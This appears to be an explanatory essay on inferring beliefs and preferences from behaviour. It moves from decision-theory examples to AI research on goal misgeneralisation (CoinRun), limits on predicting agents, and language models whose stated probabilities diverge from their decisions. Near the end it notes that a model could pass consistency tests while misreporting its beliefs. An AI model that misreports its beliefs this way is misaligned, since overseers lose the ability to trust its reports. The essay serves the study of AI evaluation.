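Thoma warns that economists who overlook this may correct people who are doing themselves no harm. They may also settle the vague cases by their own values, for example by assuming that people really prefer the healthier food. One alternative is to leave some options unranked. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's method ranks one option above another only if the person consistently chooses it across settings, excluding choices that rest on a clear mistake, such as a false belief. The other is to include values such as health openly and stop claiming that the result reflects only what the person wants.

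### Coherent in simple choices

An agent might still have definite beliefs and utilities even if only some of its preferences were consistent. Elliott proves a theorem for such agents in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*. Savage's theorem requires consistent preferences over all acts, but Elliott's requires them only over outcomes and simple gambles, which give one outcome if a proposition is true and another if it is false. The agent can rank more complicated options in any way. Allais's problem doesn't affect Elliott's theorem, because gamble 2 has three possible outcomes and so isn't a simple gamble.

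The beliefs and utilities come out in three steps, following a method that the philosopher Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s:

1. Find a proposition that the agent considers as likely as not. If the forager prefers a meal to nothing, but doesn't care whether heads brings the meal and tails nothing or the reverse, it gives heads a probability of one half.
2. Use the coin to compare differences in utility. If an even chance of outcomes a and d is as good as an even chance of b and c, then a exceeds b by as much as c exceeds d.
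3. Calculate the agent's probability for any other proposition P from how much it values a gamble on P:

P(P) = [U(gamble) − U(worse outcome)] / [U(better outcome) − U(worse outcome)].

For example, suppose a gamble gives the forager a prize worth 10 if a bush is safe and 0 if it isn't. If the forager values this gamble at 9, then the forager assigns a probability of 0.9 to the bush being safe.

The theorem yields one probability for each proposition in a list that the theorist supplies, and utilities that are unique up to the choice of scale. The probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1, but the probabilities can otherwise be incoherent. In Elliott's example, an agent gives P a probability of 0.75 and "P or Q" only 0.25, although "P or Q" is true whenever P is.

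The theorem's most demanding axiom requires all gambles on the same proposition to imply the same probability. Elliott doubts that ordinary people meet this axiom, and shows that without it the theorem gives a range of probabilities. Suppose the forager assigns a value of 6.4 to a gamble on the same bush with prizes worth 8 and 0, which implies a probability of 0.8. The range is then 0.8 to 0.9, which Elliott interprets as a limit on what the forager's belief could be. An agent that cannot rank all the outcomes may get a range of utilities too, which would suit some of Thoma's vague agents. Elliott also assumes that the agent neither likes nor dislikes risk in these gambles, and leaves experiments to test how closely people fit the axioms.

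Elliott treats preferences as mental states that choices may not fully reveal. We could therefore use the theorem to distinguish the original forager from the hardy one by how they rank outcomes such as "I get nuts and the berries are safe". As with Jeffrey's theory, though, we might never observe those rankings.

The theorem doesn't give Joe coherent preferences, because cake and fruit are simple outcomes and his ranking of them changes with the display. One could say he is ranking "cake at the front" against "fruit at the back". The economist Michael Bacharach argued that decision theory has no rule about which options count as the same, so Joe may be consistent under his own descriptions. But the more finely we describe the options to fit what he does, the closer we come to the trivial utility function that fits any behaviour.

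### Belief, preference or reasoning

Suppose a diner slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, then notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which they have always liked less than Xi'an noodles. The diner now orders the Xi'an noodles. Experiments have found this pattern in many kinds of choice. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, shows that two mathematically identical models can explain the pattern as the result of different faults.

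In the structural model, based on work by Andrew Howes and colleagues, the diner has a stable ranking of the dishes but can consult it only through noisy samples. Seeing Xi'an noodles easily beat Lanzhou noodles suggests that Xi'an noodles rank highly, so the diner's choice changes although the ranking stays the same. In the dispositional model, based on work by Thomas Icard, the diner's preferences are just the tendency to produce such samples. Icard compares this to a Galton box, in which balls bounce off rows of pegs and pile up in a bell curve, although nothing in the box stores that shape.

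| | Structural model | Dispositional model |
|---|---|---|
| What the preferences are | A stable ranking that the diner sees imperfectly | A tendency whose results vary with the menu |
| Are they consistent? | Yes | Not in general |
| Do choices always reflect them? | No | Yes |
| Where the fault lies | In how the diner consults the ranking | In the preferences |

Aronowitz argues that we cannot use the theory of ideal agents to choose between the models, because it specifies which acts are rational and not how an agent works inside. Brain scans may not help either, since nobody has said what would count as finding a stored preference. The structural model is simpler for agents that are nearly always consistent, and the dispositional model is simpler for very erratic ones, but people seem to be somewhere in between. Aronowitz suggests that we need new standards for imperfect agents, including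 standards of efficiency and partial coherence.

Repeated choices can make one description of an agent more natural than another, because noise averages out over many samples while some biases remain. If the diner always settles on eggplant after thinking for long enough, we can reasonably say that the diner has a stable preference for it and that other choices were hasty. If the menu still affects the choice however long the diner thinks, we have less reason to believe in a hidden ranking.

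### Berries at the front

We can compare the original forager with a "display forager" at home. The display forager knows that 90 per cent of the berries are safe, but when it finds a pile of berries and a pile of nuts, it takes whichever is in front. We can test several explanations for this behaviour.

| Change | What it would show if the display stopped mattering |
|---|---|
| Let the forager see that the piles are in a random order | A false belief, such as that the food in front is fresher |
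| Draw its attention to both piles and give it time | A fault in reasoning, such as overlooking the pile at the back |
| Put both piles equally close, with one still more prominent | A preference for food that takes less effort, which is no mistake |

If the display still matters after all three changes, the forager may have no settled preference between berries and nuts, and measuring its choices more exactly would not necessarily reveal one. Suppose it values the berries at 1 more than the nuts when the berries are in front, and at 3 less when the nuts are in front. If being in front adds the same amount to either food, the forager prefers nuts by 1 once that effect is removed. But if it judges correctly when the berries are in front and misjudges when the nuts are, it prefers berries by 1. The numbers fit both accounts, as the two prices for the coffee mug did.

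The original forager's mistake in the valley is easier to identify because an accurate figure for the berries changes its belief and its choice but not its utilities. Eating them was therefore a mistake by its own standards.

We can sometimes help the display forager without knowing which food it prefers. If a trader exploits its changes of mind by swapping the piles and charging a fee each time, stopping the trade would help it. If it loses nothing by changing its mind, we have no reason to interfere. The display changes its choice only when the options are close in value. In the valley, eating berries is worth −11 to a forager with the original utilities and the true odds, so a display that shifts values by 2 or 3 would not lead it to eat them.

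## Can an AI system's behaviour in a new environment be predicted from its past behaviour?

We could tell that the original forager was mistaken by its own standards because we had chosen its beliefs and utilities. The developers of an AI system usually have only a record of what it did in training and tests, and have to predict from this what it will do elsewhere. If it then fails, they would like to know whether the fault was in its beliefs or its utilities.

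### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguished two ways in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning can fail in a new environment. It may lose its abilities and get stuck or move at random. Or it may keep its abilities but use them to pursue something other than the reward it learned from, which they call goal misgeneralisation. They consider the second failure more dangerous because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do far more harm than an incompetent one.

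The main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Researchers trained the agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment, in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

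Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to define the two failures precisely. Under their definition, a goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward but a goal still describes its path better than a fixed rule does. They tested this on simulated paths through a grid. Paths that led to the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99 per cent probability of coming from an agent, according to the comparison. The probability was 7 per cent for paths that imitated a system that had memorised a single route and wandered if it started anywhere else.

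This comparison treated every accessible square as a possible goal but did not allow for false beliefs. An agent that wanted to reach the real goal, but thought the goal was still in the old place, would have taken the same path as one that wanted to reach the old place for its own sake. The method would have attributed the wrong goal to both.

### Did the agent expect to find the coin there?

A false belief could explain the CoinRun result in at least two ways. One is that the agent wants the coin and believes it is at the end of the level. The agent can run past a coin in plain view, which counts against this explanation, though Langosco and colleagues allow that the agent might not recognise a coin in an unusual place. They also tried a level with an end wall the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached this wall, it went through and kept moving right. An agent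 that expected a coin beside the wall would have had no obvious reason to go on.

Alternatively, the agent might want the reward and believe that moving right produces it. Everything the agent did fits this explanation, but it also fits the explanation that the agent wants to move right for its own sake. Moving right always led to the coin in training, so we can't tell from the rewards which explanation is correct.

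We would normally try to tell a false belief from a preference by letting the agent discover the truth. But this agent has no memory and chooses each move from the current image alone, so it cannot notice that it reached the end of a level without a reward. More training could teach it to go for the coin, but this would adjust the same network whether the original problem was a false belief or a wrong goal. The two explanations therefore account for the result equally well, and they make no different predictions that the experiment could test.

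The system contained something like an expectation. During training, a component called the critic estimated how much reward the agent would earn from then on. Langosco and colleagues examined its estimates for 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and about the same whether or not a coin was in view. They were therefore wrong about where rewards came from. But this error doesn't explain the agent's behaviour at the permeable wall, because the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and the agent went through anyway.

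Beliefs are easier to find in some other designs. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. We can check these estimates separately from the agent's behaviour. If they are wrong, the agent may pursue a target it should have rejected. Correcting them should reduce both failures that Langosco and colleagues describe.

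Low reward alone does not show whether an agent has lost its abilities or is pursuing the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also reports how well agents did at the goal the researchers suspected them of pursuing. In one game, a mouse collects keys to open chests. The relevant levels had at most three chests within reach, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably giving too much priority to keys. The mouse could still collect keys, which suggests that it had not lost its abilities.

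### What the record can rule out

These studies explained failures after they had happened. Bellot, Richens and Everitt ask what an observer could predict beforehand, even under generous assumptions, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). They suppose that the AI has a world model and always picks the act with the highest expected utility according to that model. The model is a set of equations that determine each variable from other variables and some hidden factors, so it implies what would happen if someone set a variable to a certain value. The observer cannot see the model, but has a complete record of the AI's acts, their results and the utility of each result on a scale from 0 to 1.

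The observer also assumes that the AI is "grounded", which means that its beliefs about the results of its acts are accurate in the training environment, though not necessarily elsewhere. The original forager was grounded at home, since 90 per cent of the berries there really were safe.

Many world models may fit the same record of an AI's past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues call the AI weakly predictable in a new environment if there is at least one act that it would not choose under any of these models. It is strongly predictable if all acts but one are ruled out in this way. If the AI has only two options, ruling out one settles what it will do.

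In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and the AI cannot see which type a patient is. Each patient's blood pressure is in a lower or an upper range. The developers want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure in the upper range. The table shows who recovers in training and who would recover with the second drug under two possible world models.

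| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Recovers in training | With second drug, first model | With second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upper | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | Lower | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | Lower | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Upper | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Lower | Neither | B only | A only |
| Recovery rate, A | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Recovery rate, B | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

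Both models match the training record exactly, but an AI with the first model would choose B for the new patients and an AI with the second would choose A. The observer could not determine which model the AI has by collecting more data from the training environment.

The record still narrows the possibilities. In training, 40 per cent of patients had blood pressure in the upper range, and the AI has learned that all of them recover with B and half with A. It has never seen the other 60 per cent with blood pressure in that range, so its estimates for them could be anything. Its estimated cure rate for the new patients could therefore be between 40 and 100 per cent with B, and between 20 and 80 per cent with A. The AI's preference gap, meaning the expected utility of B minus that of A, must be between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Since the gap could be negative or positive, the observer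 can't rule out either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem generalises this calculation. Suppose a change forces a variable to take the value z. If the observer knows nothing more about the particular case, they can rule out an act d\* exactly when some other act d satisfies

P_d(z) E_d(u | z) > P_d\*(z) E_d\*(u | z) + 1 − P_d\*(z).

P_d(z) is how often the variable had the value z in training when the AI chose d, and E_d(u | z) is the average utility in those cases. The left side is the lowest value the AI could expect from d, and the right side is the highest it could expect from d\*. If no act satisfies the inequality, there are always two world models that fit the record and lead to different choices.

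The AI becomes more predictable as the new conditions become more familiar. Suppose that a share s of the training patients had blood pressure in the upper range and responded to the treatments as before. B would cure at least s of the new patients, while A would cure at most 0.5s + 1 − s. The observer can rule out A if s is above two thirds.

### Weaker assumptions

Real AI systems may not maximise expected utility exactly. Bellot and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the AI reliably avoids an act only if another act is better by more than some number λ. To rule out an act, the observer must then show that the gap is above λ, not just above 0. If 80 per cent of the training patients had blood pressure in the upper range, B would be better than A by at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The observer could rule out A if λ was 0.1, but not if it was 0.3.

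They relax other assumptions too. The table gives the lowest possible gap for each treatment in the original example, where 40 per cent of training patients were in the upper range. A figure of −1 means the record provides no information about the choice.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap in favour of B | Lowest gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs about training are accurate | −0.4 | −0.8 |
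| Its probabilities for events in training may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It knows that 90 per cent of new patients are in the upper range, but not why | −0.55 | −1 |
| It knows only that something affecting blood pressure has changed | −1 | −1 |
| It pursues its own idea of recovery, which covers at least 90 per cent of real recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |

The last row concerns goal misgeneralisation. Bellot and colleagues present it as evidence that an observer could still narrow down what such an AI might do. But this assumption alone never lets the observer rule anything out, because the AI might also count every patient who fails to recover as having recovered, and could then rate A as perfect. The observer also needs a limit on the share of failures that the AI counts as recoveries. Suppose that this limit is 10 per cent and that 80 per cent of training patients were in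 the upper range. B is then worth at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the AI and A at most 0.4 + 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.64, so the observer can rule out A.

Observing an AI in several environments makes it more predictable, provided that its beliefs are accurate in each of them. But no record of its behaviour can reveal some of its beliefs, such as whether it thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of another social group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI's behaviour never narrows the range of possible answers to this question, so an observer cannot establish from behaviour alone that the AI intends to be fair.

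### Predicting without a guarantee

By the same reasoning, the CoinRun training record guarantees nothing about levels with the coin in the middle, because the agent had never seen one. When the coin was placed randomly in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent's behaviour improved greatly, even though the guarantee would still be almost useless. The bounds allow for every world model that fits the record, but a real training method produces some models much more often than others. Someone who knows the method may therefore be able to predict the agent's behaviour well even when the bounds don't support any prediction.

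In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict agents' behaviour from their training history. They trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. Some learned to find one object, such as a red cross, and others learned to find one object and then a second. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 attempts per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

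Nothing in the training required an agent to choose consistently between objects. To test whether an agent was consistent anyway, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the agent chose between objects by the softmax rule. One set of scores therefore had to account for its choices in every pair. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

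Agents also kept some of their preference for features of the first object after they had learned to find the second. Brown and Young built a simple model of how such preferences change during training. It predicted choices from an agent's training history with good accuracy, even for kinds of training it had not covered.

The details may not apply to other systems. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. The scores also describe only which object an agent tends to approach, so a high score for red crosses could mean that the agent wants them or that it expects a reward from them.

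### What an agent must know to succeed everywhere

An observer can infer much more about an agent that does well after many different changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that such an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment, which covers what would happen if something changed as well as which things usually occur together. Suppose birds gather on bushes with safe berries. A forager can find food by following the birds, but if someone scares them away, the forager needs to know whether the safe berries attracted the birds or the birds made the berries safe.

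The proof uses the points at which the agent's best act changes. Suppose an experimenter sometimes makes all the valley's berries safe for a day, and tells a forager the probability, r, that this has happened today. The other berries in the valley are safe with probability p. Eating is then worth

10r + (30p − 20)(1 − r).

With p at 0.3, this is positive when r is above 11/21, or about 0.52. An observer who knows the forager's utilities and sees it start eating at this point can solve the equation for p and get 0.3. If it starts eating at r = 0.5 instead, the observer will infer that p is one third. This forager loses at most 0.5 per choice, so a small loss goes with a small error in the inferred probability. The original forager, which thinks that p is 0.9, would eat whatever the value of r and could lose up to 11.

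Richens and Everitt show that for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, an observer can recover a model of the causes and probabilities of everything that affects an agent's utility from how the agent's decisions respond to changes in its environment. If the agent is nearly optimal, the model is nearly correct. They assume that the observer knows the utility function, that the agent knows what has changed, and that the agent's act does not alter the environment. The agent must also do well after a very large set of changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how that treatment affects the patients' diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

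Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. Their method amounts to offering the agent bets. We ask it to try an action n times, and to commit itself beforehand to either at most k successes or more than k. If n is 100 and a good agent switches sides when k is about 30, the action probably succeeds about 30 per cent of the time. More generally, suppose the agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of some result of an action, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

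√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.10 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 501. An agent that can achieve long sequences of goals must therefore have learned a great deal about its environment, even if it often fails. The result does not apply to agents that optimise only for the next step, which can choose perfectly without revealing anything about these probabilities. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

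*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extended these results to agents that do well only on average, choose partly at random or see only part of their environment. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. An agent that picks the worse side a fifth of the time wins 68 per cent of its bets, which is 15 per cent below the best possible rate. Conversely, an agent whose rate is at most 15 per cent below the best must pick the worse side at most a fifth of the time, so its choices must reflect the difference between the two probabilities. But Nayebi points out that no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test, and CoinRun's training never tested the distinction between the coin and the end of the level.

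### What a failure leaves open

An agent that fails after a change may still have a causal model. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough, in principle, for an agent to find good acts after a change. So if an agent knows what has changed and still does badly, its model is inaccurate, it reasons badly from the model, or it is pursuing something other than the utility we score it by. We can't tell which from a single failure. Even if the model is inaccurate, it may be wrong only in part. The original forager was mistaken about the valley's berries but could still find its way round a hedge.

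The theorems require a model only of things that affect the agent's utility. If the CoinRun agent's goal is to reach the right-hand end, it can achieve that goal wherever the coin is, without any model of coins.

The theorem about general agents can also help recover false beliefs. In its main form, it recovers the true probabilities from an agent that succeeds. Richens and colleagues add that if the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, whether it is true or false. This requires weaker assumptions about rationality than Savage's theorem does, but the agent must pursue the goals we give it. If we asked the CoinRun agent to get the coin and it ran to the right, the method would attribute a false belief about the coin to the agent, even if it had only ever wanted to move right.

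### What language models say and what they do

A language model's stated expectations may have little to do with its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using descriptions of patients. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. There were four tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, each with 200 cases repeated five times. The models were GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout.

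The first test was whether the stated probability included all the relevant information the model had. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 60 per cent probability of heart disease, and 60 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 50 patients, of whom 40 have it, but only 20 of the other 50 do. The stated probability is right on average, but the patients the model diagnoses are twice as likely to have the disease as the rest, so its decisions must reflect information that the probability left out. The second test was whether, as the stated probability rose, the model's decisions shifted consistently towards diagnosis or another action that is better if the patient is ill.

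Neither test requires the researchers to know the model's utilities or assume that it always picks the best act. Their only assumption is that the model's utility depends solely on its decision and whether the patient has the condition. Without this assumption, the trivial utility function would fit any set of decisions.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure the size of the problem, Yamin and colleagues predicted who was ill from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the error, averaged over the four tasks, and how many tasks gave clear evidence that decisions changed with the stated probability.

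| Model | Reduction in error (95% confidence interval) | Tasks where decisions clearly moved with the probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 3 of 4 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 2 of 4 |

For the first three models, the stated probability contained most of the information that the decisions revealed. It was less informative for Llama-4 Scout. That model also changed its probabilities most when the researchers reworded the question, and it was the only one whose decisions clearly moved the wrong way on one task (fever). The average reduction in error was also larger for heart disease (16 per cent) than for fever (2 per cent).

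The probabilities given by a single model were also often inconsistent with one another. The probability a model gives that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after being told the answer to a further question, weighted by the probability it gives each answer. All the models broke this rule, and those that did well on the other tests did not necessarily follow it more closely.

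Researchers can also look for beliefs inside a model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moved through text versions of small mazes. The researchers decoded a rough map from the model's internal activity, including approximate positions for the model and its goal, and its moves were broadly consistent with this map. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its inefficient moves were towards the key. The model might have believed that it needed the key, or it might just have had a habit of collecting keys. The map can't show which, because the model could represent every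 position correctly and still be wrong about what the key was for.

We therefore need to test a stated belief before using it to explain a failure. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical model that doesn't ask patients enough follow-up questions. It may be too confident in its diagnosis or reluctant to bother the patient. If it reports being 95 per cent sure when it should be 60 per cent sure, and it asks more questions when it reports less confidence, overconfidence is a good explanation. If it correctly reports 60 per cent and still asks nothing, its preferences or reasoning are more likely to be at fault. If its questions are unrelated to its reported confidence, the report doesn't help explain the failure.

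Passing both tests would show only that an agent with the reported beliefs could have made the same decisions. It would not prove that the model holds those beliefs, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while misreporting its own. A model's reports might also match its decisions in familiar cases but not in unfamiliar ones, so researchers should repeat the tests in the environment where it failed. They could also give the model an accurate probability and see whether its decision changes, as we did when we told the foragers how many of the valley's berries were safe.
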